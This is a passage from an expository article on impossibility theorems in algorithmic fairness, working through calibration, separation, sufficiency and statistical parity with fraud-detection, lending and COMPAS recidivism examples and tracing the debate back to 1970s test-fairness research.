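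None of this depends on prejudice in the data or the developer. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a test that estimates the probability of carrying a disease, where more women than men are carriers. Unless the test is perfect, its estimates must be skewed for at least one sex, or be higher on average for healthy people of one sex than the other, or be higher on average for carriers of one sex than the other. They call this a fact about risk estimates, "not a fact about medicine".

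### Equal base rates do not guarantee a useful fair score

If both groups had a base rate of 6%, both would have the equation 0.94x + 0.06y = 0.06, and any point on that line would be consistent with calibration. Balance would then require both groups to be at the same point, so the score would have to recognise positives equally well in both.

The one-bin assignment always satisfies this, at x = y = 0.06, but a more informative one may not. The most accurate assignment gives each feature vector its own bin with p_σ as the score, and if the features reveal more about A than about B, A's positives will have a higher average score. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a balanced score can improve on one bin exactly when two calibrated scores exist, each with more than one value. One must give A's positives an average at least as high as B's, and the other must give B's positives an average at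 least as high as A's. Using each of the two for a suitable random fraction of people then produces a balanced score. If everyone with the same features must go to the same bin, deciding whether any such score exists is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known.

### What calibration preserves

Under calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate, so in one sense a calibrated score preserves base rates across all members of the group. But calibration violates base-rate preservation as defined in Claim 1, which concerns only flagged members.

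Suppose an office flags everyone in the example who scores 0.4. Precision is then 40% in both groups, although the base rates are 5% and 10%. The average score of group A is still 5%, because it also includes the 7,000 people who score 0. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, express the relationship in one equation:

base rate = flag rate × precision + (1 − flag rate) × share of positives among the unflagged

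The base rate is a weighted average of the share of positives among flagged people (the precision) and the share among unflagged people, so it lies between them. For group A, it is 12.5% × 40% + 87.5% × 0% = 5%. If higher scores lead to more flags, precision is above the base rate and the share among unflagged people is below it.

By the same algebra, when scores are calibrated, precision in a group is the average score of its flagged members. An office could find the fraud rate in group A without auditing anybody by averaging the scores of all 8,000 members. If it averaged only the scores of the 1,000 it flagged, it would get 40%, which is the precision in group A.

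Precision can also differ between groups. It is equal in the example only because every flagged member has the same score. If half of A's flagged members scored 0.4 and half scored 0.6, while all of B's flagged members scored 0.4, precision would be 50% in A and 40% in B. Benger and Ligett stress that this happens even when every score is the true probability.

Calibration is also a weak guarantee by itself. A procedure that gave every member of A a score of 0.05 and every member of B a score of 0.10 would be perfectly calibrated within groups, even though it judged people only by their group. Verifying calibration also requires labels, which the users of an outlier detector do not have.

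### Group membership and human judges

Letting the procedure see which group a person belongs to does not solve the problem, because the theorem covers that case too. Kleinberg and colleagues replace each feature vector with two copies, one for members of each group. The features then reveal the group, and the two copies can have different values of p_σ. The proof works unchanged because it does not assume that the groups share feature vectors.

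The detector from the start of the running example has a true positive rate of 60% in both groups, but its precision is 30% in A and 60% in B. An office that ignored the group would give all flagged people the overall figure of 0.36 and all unflagged people 0.027. Positives would then average the same score in both groups, and negatives would average 0.051 in A and 0.042 in B, but the scores would be badly calibrated within each group. An office that used the group could calibrate the scores within groups by giving flagged people 0.30 in A and 0.60 in B, and unflagged people 0.022 in A and 0.044 in B. Positives would then average 0.19 in A and 0.38 in B, so the scores would lose balance for the positive class. Negatives would average 0.043 in A and 0.069 in B, so the group with the higher average would change from A to B.

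The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so a caseworker who estimates risks by intuition faces the same constraint as a statistical model. If the caseworker only says yes or no, the score for each answer can be the share of positives among the people who receive it.

### What the theorem does assume

Each group must contain both positives and negatives, because otherwise one of the averages is undefined. The labels must be the true ones, and the conditions must hold exactly, although Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version.

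A less obvious assumption is that the outcome is yes or no. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) constructs a case with a numerical outcome in which the conflict disappears. In terms of unpaid tax, suppose people owe anything from £0 to £1,000, with every amount equally likely. The procedure's only input is whether a person owes more than £500, and it predicts £750 if so and £250 if not. Group 1 makes up 90% of the people who owe more than £500 and 10% of those who owe less, and within each half the amount owed is unrelated to group. Members of group 1 then owe £700 on average and members of the other group £300.

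The predictions are calibrated, since people with a prediction of £250 owe £250 on average in both groups. They are also balanced, because two people who owe the same amount always get the same prediction. Yet they are wrong by up to £250. With a yes-or-no outcome, a calibrated score that gave all positives one value and all negatives another would have to be perfect. A numerical outcome allows errors that are unrelated to group.

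This exception is narrow, because Elzayn and Goldin also prove that the impossibility still holds under two conditions. The first is that a group's share of the population rises or falls steadily with the outcome. The second is that predictions change no faster than the outcome does, so that people whose debts differ by £1 get average predictions that differ by at most £1. The tax example violates the second condition, because the prediction jumps by £500 as the debt passes £500. A model that shrinks its predictions towards the average, as cautious models tend to, would not produce such a jump.

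### Weakening calibration

Calibration requires each score to equal the true probability of being positive. Sufficiency drops this requirement, which is arguably about accuracy rather than fairness, and requires only that people with the same score be equally likely to be positive in both groups. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that sufficiency still conflicts with separation. The proof takes a score that satisfies both and replaces each value with the true share of positives among the people who have it. The new score is calibrated within groups, and it satisfies separation because it depends only on the old one. If base rates differ, the new score must be perfect by Theorem 1.1, so the old score must already have distinguished positives from negatives without error.

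Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, weaken calibration differently, to a condition they call base rate tracking. It requires only that the gap between average score and base rate be the same in every group. The idea is that a procedure should treat groups differently only to the extent that their base rates differ. Giving every member of A a score of 0.08 and every member of B a score of 0.13 would satisfy the condition, since both averages are 3 points above the group's base rate, but neither score would be calibrated. Calibration implies base rate tracking, because it makes the gap zero in every group.

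Even this much weaker condition is incompatible with the two balance conditions (which Stewart and colleagues call equalised odds) unless base rates are equal or the score is perfect. If x and y are the same in both groups, a group's average score is x + p(y − x), so

difference in average scores = (y − x) × difference in base rates

Base rate tracking requires the difference between the groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If the base rates differ, y − x must be 1. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, this is possible only when y = 1 and x = 0. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is a special case of this result.

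Stewart and colleagues make the same claim for a ratio version, which requires average score divided by base rate to be equal across groups. They omit the proof, and the claim is too strong. Dividing the average score by p gives x(1 − p)/p + y, which is the same in both groups only if x = 0, but y can then take any value. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) contains a counterexample, presented for another purpose. One group has three members and the other four, and each contains two positives. In each group one positive scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The average scores are 1/3 and 1/4, exactly half the base rates of 2/3 and 1/2, and both balance conditions hold, yet half of the positives score 0. The ratio version therefore rules out only scores that give some negatives more than zero, though in most applications that includes nearly every score.

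Nielsen and Stewart propose weakening calibration to a condition they call spanning, which removes the conflict. Spanning requires only that each group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores in the group. If a group's base rate is 25%, for example, spanning rules out giving everyone in the group a score above 25%. It rules out little else, and Nielsen and Stewart do not claim that it is enough for fairness.

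The miscalibrated score in the table above satisfies spanning and both balance conditions. In each group, negatives average 0.04 and positives 0.40, and the base rate lies between the two. But y − x is 0.36, so the groups' average scores differ by only 36% of the true difference, or 1.8 percentage points instead of 5. Fraud is twice as common in B as in A, but B's average score is only 1.3 times A's. Any imperfect score that satisfies both balance conditions understates the difference between groups in this way, and the smaller the gap between its average scores for positives and negatives, the more alike the groups appear.

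## Equal precision and equal error rates in yes-or-no predictions

Officials who receive a risk score usually have to turn it into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to detain a defendant. The best-known dispute about fairness in prediction concerned yes-or-no flags based on such scores. One side compared the groups' error rates, the other compared their precision, and both had correct figures. A short equation shows why an imperfect detector can rarely have both equal error rates and equal precision across groups when base rates differ.

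### What ProPublica measured and what Northpointe answered

COMPAS, a commercial program made by Northpointe, gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that American courts increasingly used such scores to decide who could go free, and accused COMPAS of bias against black defendants.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the method and the counts. The news organisation obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept those assessed before trial, and searched public records for new arrests within two years. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, so ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more as a flag. Its counts give these rates:

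| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (reoffended) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Flag rate (scored 5 or more) | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Reoffended among the unflagged | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

The false negative rate is the share of positives that the detector misses, or 1 minus the true positive rate. ProPublica based its case on the last two rows. COMPAS flagged Black defendants who did not reoffend at nearly twice the rate of white defendants who did not, and it missed white reoffenders far more often than Black ones. ProPublica was therefore applying separation, which requires equal error rates.

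Northpointe, since renamed equivant, objects in its *Response to ProPublica* that these statistics do not account for the groups' different base rates. The company's formal reply appealed to predictive parity. Flagged defendants of both races reoffended at about the same rate, with a gap of 3.8 percentage points, slightly less than two standard errors. Sufficiency requires predictive parity and also equal reoffending rates among unflagged defendants. COMPAS fails the second requirement at this cut-off, because 35.0% of unflagged black defendants reoffended, compared with 28.8% of unflagged white defendants.

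Other critics of ProPublica defended COMPAS because it was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Chouldechova wrote in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) that calibration guarantees predictive parity at any cut-off, but corrected this in the revised version (2017). Calibrated scores can also leave a gap in reoffending rates between unflagged defendants of different races. White defendants' scores bunched at the bottom of the scale while black defendants' scores were spread evenly, so the low-risk label covered more 1s among white defendants and more 4s among black defendants.

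The base rates are uncertain. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year files. The data also count new arrests rather than new offences. Chouldechova cites FBI clearance rates of 46% for violent crimes and 19.4% for property crimes, so some defendants counted as not reoffending probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders from one group more often, every rate in the table could be misleading.

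### An equation linking precision and error rates

Chouldechova settled the logical part of the dispute with one identity. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for precision, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of n people, the detector produces (1 − FNR) × p × n true positives and FPR × (1 − p) × n false positives. Precision also determines the ratio between these two counts. If 30% of flags are right, there are 70 false positives for every 30 true ones, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. So

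FPR × (1 − p) = (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR) × p

and dividing both sides by 1 − p gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both, so their false positive rates must be proportional to their odds, p/(1 − p). Groups with different base rates therefore have different false positive rates.

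In the running example, the odds of being a positive are 5/95 in group A and 10/90 in group B, so they are 2.11 times as high in B. Suppose that a detector has a precision of 30% and a true positive rate of 60% in both groups. In A it flags 800 people, of whom 240 are positives, as before, and 560 are negatives. In B it finds 120 positives, so at the same precision it flags 400 people, of whom 280 are negatives. The false positive rate is 560/7,600 = 7.4% in A and 280/1,800 = 15.6% in B, so it is also 2.11 times as high in B.

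A designer could keep other rates equal instead. The table holds group A fixed and shows what happens to B under four choices.

| | Group A | B, same precision and true positive rate | B, same precision and false positive rate | B, same error rates | B, same precision and share of positives among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 30% | 30% | 30% | 47.5% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | 28.4% | 60% | 84% |
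| False positive rate | 7.4% | 15.6% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 21.8% |
| Positives among the unflagged | 2.2% | 5.0% | 7.9% | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| Flag rate | 10% | 20% | 9.5% | 12.6% | 28% |
| Flag rate ÷ base rate | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 1.26 | 2.8 |

Equal precision therefore does not by itself determine which group's innocent members are flagged more often. If the detector misses enough of B's fraudsters, it can flag innocent people in both groups at the same rate, but then it catches 60% of A's fraudsters and only 28% of B's.

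An imperfect detector can have equal precision and equal error rates in one case, when it makes no false positives and finds the same share of positives in each group. Precision is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever the base rates. A detector that flagged 60% of the positives in each group and nobody else would meet these conditions while missing 240 of the 600 positives. It would still fail full sufficiency, because 2.1% of unflagged people in A and 4.3% in B would be positives. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem for calibrated scores has no such exception, since calibration also covers people with low scores.

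### How much of the COMPAS gap the identity explains

Chouldechova applied the identity to ProPublica's data on 6,150 black and white defendants, whose recidivism rates were 51% and 39% respectively. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and it satisfied predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 or higher (a cut-off of 4 flags scores of 5 to 10). Both error rates differed between the groups across the range of cut-offs. Some critics had argued that 4 was too low and that 7 would be a fairer test of COMPAS, but the gaps in error rates were still large at 7. ProPublica had also tried flagging only the scores that COMPAS labels high, and found that black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not reoffend.

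She calls the gaps in error rates "a direct consequence" of applying an instrument with predictive parity to groups with different base rates. The identity supports a slightly weaker claim, that some gap had to exist. At ProPublica's cut-off, the false positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, and the identity splits that number into three factors:

- 1.63 from the odds of reoffending
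- 1.38 from the true positive rate (72% against 52%)
- 0.85 from the slightly higher precision among black defendants.

With equal precision and equal true positive rates, the ratio would have been 1.63. The difference between that and the actual ratio depends on the distribution of this score's flags at this cut-off.

Chouldechova calculates that, with precision at 59% in both groups, lowering COMPAS's false positive rate for black defendants to the rate for white defendants would have raised the share of black reoffenders it missed from 28% to around 70%.

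Longer criminal records don't account for the whole difference either. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high. This is consistent with the identity, which holds in any subgroup. If black and white defendants with the same number of prior offences have different base rates, a flag that is equally precise for both must have unequal error rates in that subgroup too, unless it produces no false positives.

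### From error gaps to differences in punishment

An error rate harms people only through what officials do with the flag, so Chouldechova added a simple sentencing rule. A defendant with a low-risk result gets the minimum penalty, t_min, and a defendant with a high-risk result gets the maximum, t_max. (The 2017 version prints the two penalties the wrong way round in the definition of the rule, but its results use the right order.) The average penalty in any set of defendants is then

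t_min + (t_max − t_min) × share flagged

Among people who do not reoffend, the share flagged is the false positive rate. Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes the t_min at the front and leaves

difference in average penalty = (t_max − t_min) × difference in false positive rates

The same formula holds for people who do reoffend, with true positive rates. With ProPublica's rates and penalties of zero and 12 months in jail, black defendants who did not reoffend would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants who did not. Among reoffenders, the difference would be 2.4 months. Both differences disadvantage the group with the higher base rate, which Chouldechova expects will usually happen under predictive parity.

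She also simulated sentences for the Broward defendants using penalty ranges from Pennsylvania's guidelines. In the simulation, Black defendants received longer average sentences than white defendants, both among those who reoffended and among those who did not, at every level of charge except the most serious, where the samples were small. The result was similar when the sentence rose in equal steps with the score instead of jumping at a cut-off. She gave every defendant the same prior record score because she could not calculate reliable individual scores from the data. She also assumed that a flag is bad for the person who gets it. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who receives help, in which case the same gap in error rates would favour the group with more flags.

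### Thorndike's rule and the debate of the 1970s

Equal precision and equal true positive rates have another consequence, which is visible in the second column of the table. Group B has twice A's base rate and twice its flag rate. By Bayes' rule, in every group

flag rate / base rate = true positive rate / precision

If precision and the true positive rate are both the same in all groups, then so is the ratio on the left, and flag rates are proportional to base rates. More generally, any two of these conditions (equal precision, equal true positive rates and proportional flag rates) imply the third.

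In 1971, the psychologist Robert Thorndike proposed defining fairness as proportional flag rates. He was writing about tests used to select people for colleges and jobs, where a flag is an offer of a place and a positive is an applicant who would succeed. Cole's *Bias in Selection* illustrates Thorndike's rule with two groups in which 50% and 80% of members would succeed. Under the rule, a fair procedure selects from the two groups at rates in the ratio 50 to 80.

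Thorndike was answering an earlier definition by Anne Cleary, who worked for the company that ran the American college admission tests. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the argument to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led researchers to ask whether such tests discriminated. For Cleary, a test was biased against a group if it consistently predicted lower performance than the group's members later achieved. Her criterion is close to sufficiency. Thorndike objected that a test could meet it and still select too few people from the lower-scoring group.

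Richard Darlington put the competing definitions into one notation in the same year, using three correlations: between group and score, between group and outcome, and between score and outcome. Suppose that group and outcome have a correlation of 0.2, and that score and outcome have a correlation of 0.5. The definitions then require different correlations between group and score:

- Cleary's requires 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.
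- Thorndike's requires 0.2.
- A definition close to separation requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.
- Statistical parity requires 0.

Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions can agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later. Darlington's version is less general because, as Hutchinson and Mitchell point out, correlations fully capture sufficiency and separation only when the variables follow a multivariate normal distribution.

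Nancy Cole then argued that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group, a condition now called equal opportunity. She compared the definitions using numerical examples. In one, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. The test predicts performance equally well for both groups, but 31% of minority applicants would succeed, compared with 50% of majority applicants.

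| Rule | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off for everyone | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Selection in proportion to success (Thorndike) | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal opportunity (Cole) | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Equal selection rates | 20% | 20% |

The number of minority applicants who get a place ranges from 4 or 5 to 20 depending on the rule, although the test and the applicants stay the same. Thorndike's rule and equal opportunity give different results here, so precision must differ between the groups under either rule.

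Thorndike's rule also has an internal problem. If it is fair to select people in proportion to success, it seems equally fair to reject them in proportion to failure, but it is rarely possible to do both. In the second column of the table of detectors, the flag rate is twice the base rate in both groups, so the selection version holds. The rejection version fails, because the share of people without a flag divided by the share of negatives is 90/95 = 0.95 in A and 80/90 = 0.89 in B. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick showed in 1976 that both versions can hold only if base rates are equal or each group's flag rate equals its base rate. For this reason, *Definition and measurement of selection bias* calls the rule "inherently inconsistent" when the number of places is not fixed.

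Petersen and Novick also considered the combinations now known as separation and sufficiency. They rejected both as needing unusual circumstances, but Hutchinson and Mitchell found a flaw in their argument. Petersen and Novick thought that equal true positive and true negative rates required equal base rates. The fourth column of the table is a counterexample, since B has the same error rates as A but twice the base rate. In this case, separation rules out equal precision.

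The definitions are easiest to compare when written as fractions of the same four counts, as Lewis (1979) did for equal precision, equal true positive rates and Thorndike's ratio in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*. She did the work for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which had to show that its training programme for air traffic controllers was fair. She simulated 100 samples of 1,000 people, assigned 100 people in each to a minority at random, and found no statistical reason to prefer any of the three definitions. But both groups came from one population, so their base rates differed only by sampling error and the design could not show the conflict between the definitions.

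Hutchinson and Mitchell report that research on quantitative definitions of fair selection seems to have stopped soon after a special journal issue in 1976, because nobody could say which definition to prefer. When the COMPAS dispute began, most of the fairness conditions each side used had been in print for 40 years.

### Miconi's three-way conflict

*The impossibility of "fairness"* (Miconi, 2017) compares three measures: the chance of a flag given the true outcome, the chance of the outcome given the flag, and the flag rate divided by the base rate. The third is Thorndike's ratio, which the paper reintroduces without naming him. The paper states that if base rates differ and the detector makes both kinds of error, equalising any one of the three measures across groups forces the other two to differ.

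The running example is consistent with this claim only because each of the first two measures is a pair of rates. In the second column of the table, both groups have a true positive rate of 60%, a precision of 30% and a ratio of 2, so they match on one rate from each measure. Equality in the first measure means separation, which the detector fails because its false positive rates are 7.4% and 15.6%. Equality in the second means sufficiency, which it fails because 2.2% of unflagged people in A and 5.0% in B are positives.

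Read this way, the result is correct. Under separation, dividing the flag rate by the base rate gives

flag rate / base rate = TPR + FPR × (1 − p)/p

where TPR is the true positive rate. The last fraction falls as the base rate rises, so the ratio must be lower in the group with the higher base rate. In the example it is 2.0 in A and 1.26 in B. Sufficiency has the opposite effect, provided that flagged people are more likely than unflagged people to be positives. A detector with A's precision and A's share of positives among the unflagged has to flag 28% of B, which is 2.8 times B's base rate.

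Proportional flag rates guarantee only that at least one rate in each pair differs. They don't determine which one, and the other can be equal. Miconi concedes in the discussion that a detector could equalise the ratio, precision and the true positive rate together. The abstract's statement that the three measures are "all mutually exclusive" therefore holds only for complete pairs of rates. This matters because auditors often report only one rate from each pair.

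Miconi also compared flag rates with base rates for COMPAS. COMPAS flagged 14% more black defendants than reoffended, and 12% fewer white defendants than reoffended. Sufficiency would produce differences in these directions, although COMPAS only roughly met sufficiency at that cut-off.

### When the direction of the gaps is fixed

Chouldechova's identity shows that at least one error rate differs between groups, but not which rate differs or which group does worse. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, answers both questions for a large class of scores by adding two assumptions.

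One assumption is that the scores meet sufficiency and that the likelihood of being a positive rises with the score. COMPAS deciles can meet this condition even though a score of 7 does not mean a 70% risk. The other assumption is that the two groups have a monotone likelihood ratio, which means that the share of group B with a given score, divided by the share of group A with that score, never falls as the score rises. Roughly, B is more over-represented at higher scores.

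Under these assumptions, Camp proves that at any cut-off that leaves some people on each side, the group with the higher base rate has a higher flag rate, a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Its precision and its share of positives among unflagged people are at least as high as the other group's. A single cut-off on such a score therefore could not produce the detectors in the table that equalise the true positive rate or the false positive rate. Equalising either rate would require different cut-offs for the two groups or a different score.

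Camp also proves minimum sizes for the gaps. At least one of these must be true:

- The ratio of the groups' false negative rates is at least as large as the ratio of their base rates.
- The ratio of their false positive rates is at least as large as the ratio of their shares of negatives.

Each ratio divides the larger rate by the smaller. For COMPAS, the two minimums are 1.31 and 1.25. The actual ratios at ProPublica's cut-off were 1.71 and 1.91, both well above the minimums. The guarantee is much weaker for rare properties. In the running example, the minimums are 2 and 95/90, or about 1.06, so a detector could satisfy the theorem with false positive rates that differ by only about 6%.

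One can check both assumptions from a model's scores and outcomes, and Camp found that COMPAS approximately met them. The ratio of black to white defendants rose with the decile score, so ProPublica would have found error gaps in the same direction at any cut-off.

The pattern depends on who was in the data as well as on how COMPAS scored them. Camp imagines a county whose police arrest many more black residents for minor offences, which adds low-risk people to the pool of black defendants. The false positive rate for black defendants then falls, although the police have become less fair and the program has not changed. The same thing happens in the running example, where the detector has 30% precision and a 60% true positive rate in both groups. If 2,000 innocent people are added to B and the detector flags none of them, B's false positive rate drops from 280/1,800 to 280/3,800, or 7.4%,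 which is exactly A's rate. The extra people also halve B's base rate to 5%, the same as A's, so equal precision and equal error rates no longer conflict.

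## What equal flag rates rule out

Auditors often rely on statistical parity because flag rates, unlike precision and error rates, can be measured without true labels. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, by Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, describes a Dutch study of checks on student grants that compared each group's share of the selected students with its share of the population, and proves that this test is equivalent to statistical parity. If base rates differ between groups, a detector that passes the test can satisfy separation only if it is no better than chance, and it cannot satisfy sufficiency.

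### Parity and separation leave only a lottery

As shown earlier, in a group with base rate p

flag rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Separation gives both groups the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR). Subtracting group A's equation from group B's then leaves

difference in flag rates = difference in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

Equal flag rates make the left side of the equation zero. If the base rates differ, TPR must equal FPR, so the detector flags guilty and innocent people at the same rate, as a lottery would. Precision, the share of flagged people who are guilty, then equals the base rate in each group.

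The earlier detector, with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 7.4% in both groups, flagged 10% of A and 12.6% of B. This 2.6-point difference equals the 5-point difference in base rates multiplied by 52.6%, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A more accurate detector has a larger difference in flag rates, up to the full 5 points for a perfect one.

A lottery is also a poor way to minimize errors. Matsui Smola and Smola show that a yes-or-no detector satisfying both conditions makes at least as many errors as flagging nobody or flagging everybody, whichever makes fewer. A lottery that flags 10% of the example population misses 540 positives and flags 940 innocent people, for a total of 1,480 errors, compared with 600 for flagging nobody.

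### Two lines that cross at chance

Bargh and colleagues derive the same result and then draw it. Put the false positive rate on the horizontal axis of a graph and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. All the detectors that flag a share q of a group with base rate p lie on a straight line:

TPR = q/p − FPR × (1 − p)/p

The slope depends on the base rate. In A, where there are 19 negatives for every positive, the true positive rate falls by 19 points for each extra point of false positives. In B it falls by 9. Both lines pass through the point where TPR and FPR equal q, because a lottery that flags 10% of people has a flag rate of 10% in any group. Lines with different slopes cross only once, so the lottery is the only detector on both. (In Kleinberg and colleagues' proof for calibrated scores, the two lines crossed at perfect prediction.)

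In their example, people want to be flagged. A bank has 8,000 mortgage applications and preselects the applicants it expects to repay on time. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. The table shows four ways of preselecting, where a positive is someone who would repay on time.

| | TPR, experienced | TPR, young | FPR, experienced | FPR, young | Flag rate, experienced | Flag rate, young |
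|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Equal error rates | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 43% | 34% |
| Parity, equal true positive rates | 70% | 70% | 10% | 25.6% | 30% | 30% |
| Parity, equal false positive rates | 45% | 80% | 30% | 30% | 35% | 35% |

Only the lottery gives both groups the same figures throughout. In the third row, young workers who would not repay are 2.6 times as likely to be approved as experienced workers who would not. In the last row, the bank turns away 55% of the experienced workers who would repay and 20% of the young workers who would.

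Bargh and colleagues also consider a classifier that separates good borrowers from bad ones equally well in both groups. Equal flag rates then require a more lenient threshold for young workers, which raises both their true positive rate and their false positive rate. This helps the group with the lower base rate when a flag is an advantage, as it is here. In fraud detection, equalising flag rates would hurt that group, because the office would have to lower the threshold for A and would then flag innocent members of A more often than innocent members of B.

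If base rates differ between groups but flag rates are equal, either the detector is no better than random or at least one error rate differs between the groups. An auditor who knows that the base rates differ can draw this conclusion without any labels.

### All three pairs of conditions

The lottery result is one part of a theorem by Matsui Smola and Smola that covers every pair from the three families of fairness condition. Their Theorem 4.1 applies to scores as well as flags. Independence then means that the whole distribution of scores is the same in both groups, which is the equivalent of parity for scores. If base rates differ, these are the only scores that satisfy each pair:

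| Pair of conditions | Scores that satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Independence and separation | Scores unrelated to the true label |
| Separation and sufficiency | Scores that distinguish positives from negatives without error |
| Independence and sufficiency | None |

The proof of the first row starts from an identity that holds for every detector, fair or not. For flags, with each gap meaning B's figure minus A's, it is

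gap in flag rates = p_B × gap in TPR + (1 − p_B) × gap in FPR + gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR in A)

The detector from the start of the running example has equal flag rates of 10% and equal true positive rates of 60%. Its false positive rate is 2.9 points lower in B, so the right side is 0 − 2.6 + 2.6 = 0 points. The last term is positive for any detector that works in A. When flag rates are equal, the first two terms must cancel it, so the detector must flag positives or negatives at a lower rate in B than in A.

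Whole distributions matter here because two groups can have the same average score but different distributions. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that equal average scores across all members of two groups are inconsistent with their two balance conditions when base rates differ. As stated, this is slightly too strong, because a score of 0.5 for everyone meets all three requirements. Even an informative score can meet them. Suppose every positive scores 0.5, while half the negatives in each group score 0 and half score 1. Every average is 0.5, yet an office could find all the positives by flagging everyone who scores 0.5. This score still fails independence, because 5% of A and 10% of B score 0.5.

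The same theorem limits what developers can achieve by transforming data before training. Fair representation learning changes people's features so that any model trained on the result will treat the groups alike. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the transformed features satisfy independence and separation and base rates differ, they contain no information about the true label. Features that help predict the label must therefore violate at least one of the two conditions when base rates differ.

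Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, prove that parity and separation can coexist in a useful classifier if there are more than two possible outcomes. For example, suppose that 4% of one group's claims are fraudulent and 6% contain honest mistakes, while in another group 6% are fraudulent and 4% contain honest mistakes. A detector flags 60% of fraudulent claims, 60% of mistaken ones and 5% of correct ones in both groups. The overall flag rate is 10.5% in each group, because the detector flags fraudulent and mistaken claims at the same rate and together they make up 10% of each group's claims.

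Grazioso and colleagues expect such cases to be extremely rare. The differences between the groups have to cancel out exactly under the classifier's error rates, and those rates change with the choice of model and even between training runs. The exception also disappears if the office cares only about fraud, because separation fails when the detector flags 8.4% of the claims without fraud in the first group and 7.3% in the second.

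### Parity and sufficiency leave nothing

The conflict between parity and sufficiency has no exceptions. Benger and Ligett's equation for the base rate applies to each group:

base rate = flag rate × precision + (1 − flag rate) × share of positives among the unflagged

Parity makes the flag rates equal across groups, and sufficiency does the same for precision and the share of positives among the unflagged. These three quantities determine a group's base rate, so the base rates must be equal too. If they differ, no detector can satisfy both conditions. A lottery flags both groups at the same rate, but 5% of the people it flags in A are positives, compared with 10% in B. A perfect detector satisfies sufficiency but flags B at twice the rate of A.

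Kleinberg and colleagues show that when scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different average scores.

This result applies only when sufficiency and parity are required of the same output, so a calibrated score can still produce equal flag rates at a particular threshold. The calibrated scores built earlier from the example's flags were 0.30 and 0.022 in A and 0.60 and 0.044 in B. A threshold of 0.25 flags 10% of each group, so the flags satisfy parity while the scores satisfy sufficiency. The flags fail sufficiency because an official who sees only the flag can't tell whether it means a 30% risk or a 60% risk.

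### What parity still allows

Two groups can have equal flag rates and also be equal in any one of the four remaining rates. Once the flag rate is fixed, the number of positives among the flagged people is the only number that can still vary in each group, and it determines all four rates. The table keeps group A as it was and shows what equalizing each rate requires in group B, where the office flags 200 people.

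| | Group A | B, same true positive rate | B, same false positive rate | B, same precision | B, same share of positives among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Positives found | 240 | 120 | 67 | 60 | 160 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | 34% | 30% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 7.4% | 4.4% | 7.4% | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| Precision | 30% | 60% | 34% | 30% | 80% |
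| Positives among the unflagged | 2.2% | 4.4% | 7.4% | 7.8% | 2.2% |

Equal true positive rates are the easiest of these to defend. The office finds the same share of the fraud in each group and audits the same share of each group's members. But because the base rates differ, innocent members of A are more likely to be flagged than innocent members of B.

If two groups have the same flag rate and the same precision, the detector finds the same number of positives per member in each. B has twice as many positives per member, so its true positive rate must be half of A's. A detector that could find 120 positives in B would have to find only 60 and flag 60 more innocent people instead. Improving the detector in A would let the groups match at a higher precision, but no higher than 50%, because A has only 400 positives and receives 800 flags.

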